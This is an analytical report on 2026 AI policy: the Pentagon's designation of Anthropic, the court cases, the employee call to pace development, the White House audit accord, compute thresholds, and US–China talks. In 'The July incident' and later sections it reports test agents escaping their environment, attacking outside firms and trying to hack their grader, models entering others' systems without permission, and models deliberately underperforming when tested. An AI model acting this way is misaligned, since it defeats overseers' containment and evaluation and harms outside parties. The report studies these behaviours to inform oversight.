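The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might define "surveillance" and "autonomous" differently. If Amodei is right that the government can legally analyse purchased data, Parnell's assurance doesn't cover that analysis.

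### How the negotiations collapsed

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors, none of which had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree, and threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

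On 26 February Amodei publicly refused and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's latest compromise came with legal wording that would let it disregard the safeguards "at will".

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Both men accused the company of trying to control military decisions. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

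### What the designation forbids

The designation keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. An aircraft maker, for example, could not use Claude to write software for a fighter jet but could still use it to design an airliner.

Hegseth's post went much further, as it would have required a cloud company that served the army to stop selling Claude even to hospitals and banks. This could have cut Anthropic off from many of its private customers. On 26 March, a federal judge in California blocked this wider ban and Trump's order to other agencies. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic survived because Hegseth had also used a second law, and only an appeals court in Washington can review its use. On 8 April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion. By May, Anthropic could keep its contracts with other agencies but could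 not enter new defence contracts, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### The terms its rivals accepted

The part of its agreement that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. But OpenAI also announced three red lines, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Two closely match Anthropic's limits, and the third rules out high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

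| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited, even where the law allows it | OpenAI relies on existing law, the contract and its own safety system |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited if lethal and fully autonomous | OpenAI relies on the same protections and on keeping its models in the cloud |
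| Control after delivery | Anthropic can't see requests or alter the model | OpenAI runs and updates filters, and its staff stay involved |

OpenAI also said that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so that later changes to those laws would not loosen the limits. The blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, was somewhat uncertain about this. Even if the assurance holds, it doesn't address Amodei's complaint that today's law already allows too much.

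After widespread criticism, OpenAI negotiated additions that it said would prevent domestic spying. Sam Altman also said the Pentagon had promised not to use the company's services in its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, according to The Intercept (2026).

OpenAI has more technical control over its models than Anthropic had, because it can update their filters while the Pentagon is using them. Michael justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the government later conceded that the company lacked the access to do so. If a supplier's technical control had been the main concern, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried the Pentagon more.

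Less is public about the terms for Google and xAI. Under Hegseth's January policy, any new contract with either company should include the "any lawful use" clause.

### The letter from Google and OpenAI staff

By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and 40 at OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. That was about 0.1% of the workforce of Google's parent company and at least 0.4% of OpenAI's. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reports that the signatories asked their leaders to "stand together" against the Pentagon. They accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the others would give in, and wrote that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

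This is the reasoning of an assurance game. The letter did not create the necessary trust, since OpenAI announced its agreement the next day. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation. Staff pressure may have contributed to the later additions to its contract, but OpenAI also faced much other criticism at the time.

AI workers had a clearer effect in court. Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies argued in a separate brief that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about AI risks, and the California judge cited the brief in her ruling.

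### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in its favour in the California case on 27 August, and a three-judge panel in Washington ruled against it on 25 September.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's bans, and the designation under a law on military systems | The designation under a 2018 law on federal purchasing |
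| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic needed notice beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to respond |

The difference in the laws explains part of the disagreement. Congress wrote the law on military systems with sabotage by hostile forces in mind, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The 2018 law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military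 to use Claude in an operation abroad.

Lin gave less weight to both incidents. The best-known refusals had involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

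The courts also disagreed about motive. Katsas inferred from the order of events that the Pentagon had not acted because of Anthropic's speech. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon kept buying from it. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected a term that the Pentagon considered essential. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length.

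Lin replied, in effect, that the limits were as old as the advocacy. The limits had applied for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a risk, and the threat of a designation came only after the dispute became public. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The legal test in Lin's court also helped Anthropic, because once the company had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the bans, the government had to prove it would have imposed them anyway.

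Katsas explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. But a contract dispute with the military doesn't explain why Trump also banned Claude from every civilian agency, and Lin's explanation fits that wider punishment better.

### The request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the Pentagon's action. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The company's lawyers argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

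Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending in late November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to accept it, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the decision creates uncertainty for other contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

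### The government's case

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of a technology company. If Congress has allowed a military practice and elected leaders have chosen it, a supplier that forbids it puts its own judgement above theirs. Hegseth called this a "veto power" over military operations.

The practical argument is also serious. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to phone the company for an exception to one of the limits. During a missile attack, that could take too long. Even without such a call, officers might hesitate to rely on a model if they weren't sure its maker's terms allowed their mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

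These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons for designating Anthropic a security risk. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon had the right to switch, and Lin's ruling does not require it to use Claude. The 2018 law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and Anthropic's lawyer pointed out that the Pentagon could have stopped buying from the company. The government's lawyer answered that it had to act quickly.

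At the May hearing, two of the appeals judges stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every supplier's models are unpredictable, so this can't justify singling out Anthropic.

The Pentagon seems to have objected more to a company imposing the limits than to the limits themselves. Its spokesman had said it did not want either of the uses the limits prohibited. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

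### What refusing cost, and what it achieved

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, including the contract worth up to $200 million over two years. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the ban. The company feared the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

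Anthropic kept most of its business. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April. By September the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The Pentagon contract was small compared with the "several hundred million dollars" that Amodei says Anthropic gave up by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

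Anthropic's survival is only limited evidence that other companies could refuse and survive. It had many private customers, and the California court blocked the ban on contractors after a month. A smaller developer that depended on military sales might have had to give in.

The Pentagon still had access to a frontier model after Anthropic's refusal. But the refusal made the terms of military contracts a public issue, and OpenAI tightened its own agreement in response to the criticism that followed. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also refused, Hegseth could not have pointed to other vendors. He could still have tried to use the Defense Production Act, so even a united industry might have failed to keep the limits.

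Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development regardless of what competitors did on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. There is no public evidence that the decisions were connected, but the difference in commercial risk helps to explain why the company kept its limits on military use and dropped the promise to pause. Refusing two military uses put one large customer at risk, and also provoked a wider ban. Pausing while competitors continued could have left Anthropic behind the leading developers and made its models much less attractive to every customer.

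## The 2026 call to slow down and the White House accord

Seven months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development unilaterally, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down together. More than a thousand employees of competing AI companies had already asked the US government to make a coordinated slowdown possible. President Trump refused to slow down, citing China. On 29 September 2026, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on the pace of development.

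The best American models improved at least as fast over the next two months as before, though two months are too short to reveal a modest slowdown. Competition explains well why companies asked for a joint slowdown instead of slowing down on their own. Rivalry with China explains only part of what the accord leaves out, because compulsory audits would have reduced the American lead only a little.

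### The July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading its work. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

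Before the Paris summit in 2025, its organiser said there was no evidence that AI might escape human control. The July incident was limited evidence that it might. The agents took serious actions that nobody had asked for, outside the environment where OpenAI meant to keep them, but they did not cause a disaster.

Other companies had this problem too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and that Meta also disclosed an incident. Amodei considers these cases similar but less severe, and thinks every frontier developer should act as if OpenAI's accident had been its own. The public learns of such incidents largely because companies disclose them, so if a developer has reported none, that is weak evidence that its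 tests were safer.

### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 a day later. The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Shengjia Zhao (Meta AI's chief scientist) and Jasjeet Sekhon (Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer). None of the first 20 people listed worked for xAI.

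The signatories were mainly worried about automated AI research. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation can help build the next one faster. They thought capabilities might then grow too quickly for people to understand or control the systems. They argued that society might need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole.

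They therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request was narrower than some coverage suggested. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. They had asked for support in developing the means to slow it, which does not imply that they wanted a slowdown now.

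The signatories did not specify the tools. To limit the pace of AI development, a government would need at least a measure of how fast capabilities are growing, a way to check that companies comply, and some authority to decide when the limit applies. None of these existed for the whole frontier in July 2026.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. If the companies are in an assurance game, a public list of senior people from rival companies can make restraint more likely. But the signatures are only a start, because signing required little sacrifice and committed nobody to slow down. Schulman also wanted developers to begin designing coordination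 mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

### OpenAI delays Astra

OpenAI twice slowed down on its own that summer. According to Sam Altman, it paused training after the July break-in. It then delayed a new model, Astra, because it feared the model might have Critical hacking ability.

The delay was short, and by September the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, held the top score on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's conduct shows that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks to deal with a specific danger without losing its place at the frontier. It is weaker evidence about the slowdown the employees had in mind, which could last much longer and might begin before any particular model had failed a test.

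### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Amodei had two reasons for writing his essay, which he published on 12 September. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The July incident had also convinced him that a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

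Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models and making technical progress, but take long enough to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm that it is. He expects progress to feel fast even at that pace. In a later essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

He says he did not support a slowdown in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways. Researchers would have learned little about those dangers from them, and he compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

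This is a good answer to the common complaint that a pause achieves nothing because researchers wouldn't know what to do with it. But it also means the benefit depends on how companies use the time. A developer that released models half as often but moved its safety researchers to product work would not be much safer.

### The three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which he thinks could happen in a different order:

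1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team ongoing access like that of its employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and helps to assess how the company trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
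3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. It asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

### How embedded evaluators work

An ordinary outside tester receives a finished or nearly finished model, often for a limited time, and reports on what it can do. An embedded evaluator can also examine how the model was developed. Suppose a company promises that its AI agents will never start a large training run without a human's approval. A tester who sees only the final model can't tell whether the company kept that promise, but an evaluator with access to internal records and staff may be able to.

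Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October 2026, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

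Amodei and Anthropic both compare the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison describes the evaluators' access well but overstates their power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only report what it finds. Anthropic also chose METR and agreed to let it in.

Embedded evaluators matter for pacing as well as safety because, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, they could warn competitors early if a company secretly broke an agreement. But to do so, they would have to reveal something about unreleased models, which is the kind of commercial information a company is most likely to redact. A possible compromise is for them to confirm only whether the company is keeping to an agreed limit.

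### Why competition law is an obstacle

The second step could be illegal if companies took it on their own. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

An agreement to slow down looks much like a cartel. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. If five companies agreed to release better models less often, their customers would get worse products than they would under competition, and the companies would save money on research. Under US law, executives can go to prison for the clearest violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

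Good intentions may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept as a defence that competition itself was harmful. In an earlier dispute about the pace of technology, the large American carmakers settled a federal lawsuit in 1969 that accused them of conspiring to delay equipment for reducing pollution.

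The legal risk depends on the type of agreement. Companies can usually share safety research or develop common tests with little risk, and any company may slow down on its own. An agreement on release dates, the size of training runs or a maximum rate of progress would be much riskier. Courts have not settled how the law applies to such an agreement among AI developers, so a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against it.

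Governments can remove the antitrust obstacle. If Congress limited the pace of AI development by law, companies would not need to agree on anything. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor some voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. But all of these options need the federal government's support, and Trump opposed a slowdown.

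### The condition about China

Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead. The third step in his November essay is to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

His plan depends on this condition because the lead is too short for the slowdown he wants. Suppose American developers are 12 months from a critically dangerous level of capability and Chinese developers are six months behind them. If China keeps its pace, different American speeds would have the following results.

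| American pace | Americans reach the level after | Chinese developers reach it after |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 18 months |
| Two-thirds | 18 months | 18 months |
| Half | 24 months | 18 months |

If American developers slowed down enough to gain one extra year, the lower end of what Amodei hopes for, China would therefore be six months ahead. They could gain at most six months without falling behind. China would probably gain somewhat less ground than this, because its developers learn from American models and would progress more slowly if those models did. But gaining a year or two is realistic only if China also slows down or the American lead becomes much longer.

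Amodei wants both chip controls and mutual limits on AI development. The controls could lengthen the American lead, but they also make China less willing to accept limits, and Chinese state media have called his proposal an attempt to keep their country behind. He would have to convince Beijing that mutual restraint was worthwhile even though the United States would stay ahead and keep restricting China's access to chips.

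### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei outlined five elements of a possible American law on frontier AI. The first three would give outsiders more information about risks, and the last two would limit speed.

| Principle | Closest American state law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | California requires a safety framework and reports on new frontier models | Internal controls to monitor capabilities and behaviour |
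| Testing and audits | Illinois requires yearly independent audits from 2028 | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Embedded evaluators | None | The outside evaluator need not have employee-like access |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | None | None |
| Pacing the frontier | None | None |

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Amodei's word "full" matters because AI already helps with much of this work, and he doesn't propose to forbid that help. A law would have to define where help ends and full automation begins. It could, for example, require people to approve each major training run, but a two-minute approval by an engineer would hardly slow the work.

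The fifth principle is broader, because a developer could also advance too quickly by using more chips or hiring more people. Neither speed limit has an equivalent in American law. A binding rule on pace would also solve the problem with competition law. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily, but no company can fulfil the fifth alone, because it controls only its own pace.

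### Trump's answer

Trump replied in September that the United States was leading China and that he wanted it to stay that way. The argument about competition with China is strongest against a deliberate slowdown. Disclosure laws delay developers only a little, but a slowdown is meant to delay them, and a one-year slowdown would be longer than the American lead.

The argument doesn't rule out every slowdown. American developers could use a month or two of their lead for safety work and still be ahead. The argument also doesn't apply to an agreement that binds China too, since neither country would then gain on the other. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that Trump had turned down that option as well, although the two governments had agreed on an incident hotline. A president who cites China as the reason not to slow down alone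 needs a separate justification for refusing to explore slowing down together. One possible justification is that China might cheat, which is a reason to work on verification first.

Trump's argument also assumes that the lead is valuable even if developers can't control what they build. Amodei worries most about an accident with an American model, like the one in July but worse, which a six-month lead over China would not protect against.

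### Are companies free to slow down alone?

David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, replied that companies worried about the pace were free to slow down on their own. The law did allow this, and OpenAI's pauses that summer show that a company can survive a short slowdown. Anthropic did not noticeably slow its own releases after the essay, and it released its record-breaking Claude Fable 5.2 eight weeks later.

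But slowing down alone would achieve little of what Amodei wants. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.2 back, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would have kept the frontier in the same place, and Anthropic would have had less money for research and less influence over its competitors. Slowing down together might work, but companies may be forbidden to agree to it, though each is free to slow down on its own.

This defence has limits. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company that slows down briefly while its rival races loses only about 1.5% of its payoff. A developer that is truly worried about catastrophe could accept such a loss to show that it is serious, which would give its competitors more reason to believe its promises. Embedded evaluators also send this signal, but they require a much smaller sacrifice than a delay. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for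 its mission. Publicly delaying a record-breaking model in the autumn of 2026 would have been the most convincing example.

### The charge of self-interest

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that the call to slow down served Anthropic's interests. Dave Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but expected him to revise his proposals when they became inconvenient for his company.

Whether a slowdown would help Anthropic depends on its design. A year-long cap on capability would make the leading companies wait while their competitors caught up, so Anthropic would lose its advantage. A limit on how fast every developer could improve would instead preserve the current ranking, which would benefit a company near the top. Expensive audits would also benefit such a company if they applied to small companies as well as large ones. A sceptic would therefore want to know who would be exempt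 and whether companies behind the frontier could still catch up. Amodei's outline leaves much of this open.

The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July statement, and they have no reason to protect Anthropic from competition. This counts against the simplest form of the charge. But they could still share an interest with Anthropic in rules that keep newcomers out, since all three companies are established and wealthy.

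We also can't tell from a company's motives whether its warning is true. Anthropic profits if people believe its models are powerful, but the July incident still happened, and at a competitor that had strong reasons to want to avoid it. Karpf's doubt is harder to answer, because Anthropic has already withdrawn a promise to pause. That doubt is a good reason to prefer laws to voluntary pacing, a conclusion Amodei shares.

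### What the companies signed on 29 September

Trump invited technology executives to the White House after they suggested slowing down. The result was a two-page accord, whose full title includes the words "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to press reports. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the administration's new name for all AI, "super intelligence".

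Six executives signed the accord with the president: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, and Jensen Huang, who then led Nvidia, for that company. The accord thus covers all five American frontier developers, including the three that later stayed out of the Paris Call. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

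Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
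2. **An internal team.** A separate group checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

Each layer checks the one before it, much as in financial risk management at banks and listed companies. If a developer's agents repeatedly reach the internet from a closed test environment, its monitoring system should detect this. If the system misses it, the internal team might notice that the system doesn't check some connections. If that team is under pressure to keep quiet, the auditor might find the same fault, and the directors would then hear of it from someone who doesn't report to the chief executive.

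The first layer covers training as well as released models, which improves on many earlier rules. Rules that apply only at release would have come too late for the July incident, which happened during a test. The wording about hacking other systems probably reflects that incident, and Mascellino connects it to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### Is the accord binding?

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed that governments might turn the steps into law, and promised to carry them out whether or not that happens. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will keep its self-regulatory approach. The accord has no penalty for leaving, though a company that lied to its customers about having an auditor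 might break consumer protection law.

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December, representatives of the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is one of its vice chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies and the task force agreed on.

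| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have its independent board committee meet and review compliance | End of January 2027 |

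These dates make it easier to notice whether a company has done nothing, but they are less useful for judging the quality of the work. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can hire one in December and give it little to do until summer. Each company also appears free to write its own minimum standards. The last promise, to hold the board meeting in time, is the weakest, since The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim to" do so.

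The deadlines probably require the most work from Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators in their offices, and the accord allows an evaluator in place of an auditor. The accord also brings forward outside audits for large developers, which Illinois will not require until 2028.

### Does the accord limit the pace?

In the accord, the companies made no promise about the size of their training runs, the frequency of releases, the use of AI in research or the rate at which capabilities may grow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

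The accord could still delay a particular model if an auditor found a fault that took weeks to repair. But the companies promised only to fix problems, not to hold a model back until they had fixed them. The accord is weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below the threshold they had set.

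Amodei presents the accord as support for his first step, writing that it "advocated similar steps across the industry". That description is generous, because he had asked for evaluators with continuous access, and an auditor who visits twice a year would satisfy the accord. Still, the accord is the closest the Trump administration has come to endorsing any part of his plan.

Trump's argument about China explains why the accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, but it is a poor explanation for why the audits are voluntary. An auditor can examine a company's controls while its researchers keep working, so compulsory audits would cost money but barely reduce the American lead. Trump's general dislike of regulation explains the voluntary audits better, and it also fits his support for overriding state laws that have almost no effect on the speed of development.

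### Did anything slow down?

The best public measure of the pace of AI progress is the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the two months or so after Amodei's essay, it rose five points, from the 169 that GPT-6 Astra held in September to the 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 reached in November. That is roughly twice the earlier rate of 14 points a year, which would have added about 2.3 points over the same period.

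This is good evidence that nothing dramatic, such as a halt, happened. It is very weak evidence that progress sped up, because the result depends on the date of a single release. If Anthropic had released the same model in mid-January, progress would have looked normal.

Two months is also too short to detect a moderate slowdown. The scores are uncertain by several points; DeepSeek-V3.2's interval, for example, ran about three points either side of its estimate. If the pace fell by a fifth, from 14 points a year to about 11, the difference would be less than half a point after two months and would take more than a year to reach three points. Even if the pace halved, the difference would take about five months to reach three points.

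Developers had also probably done much of the work on the November models before Amodei's essay appeared. A decision in September to train more slowly would affect releases in 2027. Even then, it might not appear in public scores if companies merely kept their most capable models to themselves for longer.

A longer comparison somewhat supports Amodei's claim that progress was accelerating. OpenAI's models rose from 150 points with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 169 in September 2026. That is about 17 or 18 points a year, faster than 14 but not drastically so. The companies may see a sharper acceleration inside their own research, which the index can't measure.

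Embedded evaluators could report two things that would show more about pacing than the top score does: how long a company waits between finishing a model and using it widely, and whether it has ever held a model back because its safety work was incomplete. As of early December 2026, the clearest known delays were still OpenAI's pauses that summer, which came before both the essay and the accord.

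### Kaplan's finding and limits on compute

Governments that wanted to slow AI would probably first consider limiting compute, because chips are easier to count than improvements in algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a signatory of the July statement, published a finding on 4 December that makes this approach harder. He writes in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had usually estimated higher figures.

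The number matters because lawmakers have used it. President Biden's 2023 order had the same reporting threshold and would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. California's law also uses this threshold, but its main duties fall on any large company that has trained at least one model above it, so a developer can't escape them by training its next model more efficiently. The law would not cover a developer that reached the frontier without ever crossing the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would catch more models.

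Efficiency gains would also weaken any fixed limit on training compute, because companies could train more capable models each year with the same number of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold. To hold capabilities steady, a government would have to know the rate of improvement and lower its cap to a sixth of its level every year.

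Limits on compute would still have some use. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running large numbers of experiments. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research, and not only on its final training runs, could slow algorithmic progress too. This broader limit would be harder to enforce, because a developer runs its experiments on the same kinds of chips that answer customers' questions. An inspector who counted the chips from outside could not tell how the company was using them. Enforcement would require access to the company's internal records, which an embedded evaluator could check.

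The alternative is to limit capabilities directly, for example by requiring extra safety work whenever a model's score rises by a certain amount. Such a rule would cover progress from any source, including AI that improves its own algorithms. But the scores can be unreliable. An uncertainty of three points equals about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate, and a company could tune a model to do worse on the tests used for the rule. Some models have already underperformed on purpose after recognising that they were being tested.

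## Talks between Washington and Beijing

The main American objection to slowing AI development is that China would catch up, and a slowdown that bound both countries would answer it. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI several times since 2024, but they have not announced any negotiation about the pace of development. By early December 2026 their governments had agreed in writing on three things: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents.

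The United States and China have no agreement on the pace of AI development because President Trump wants to protect the American lead. That doesn't explain why they had not publicly defined what counts as an incident, since a definition would not slow any developer down.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

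The two sides had sent different kinds of officials. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, while the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change.

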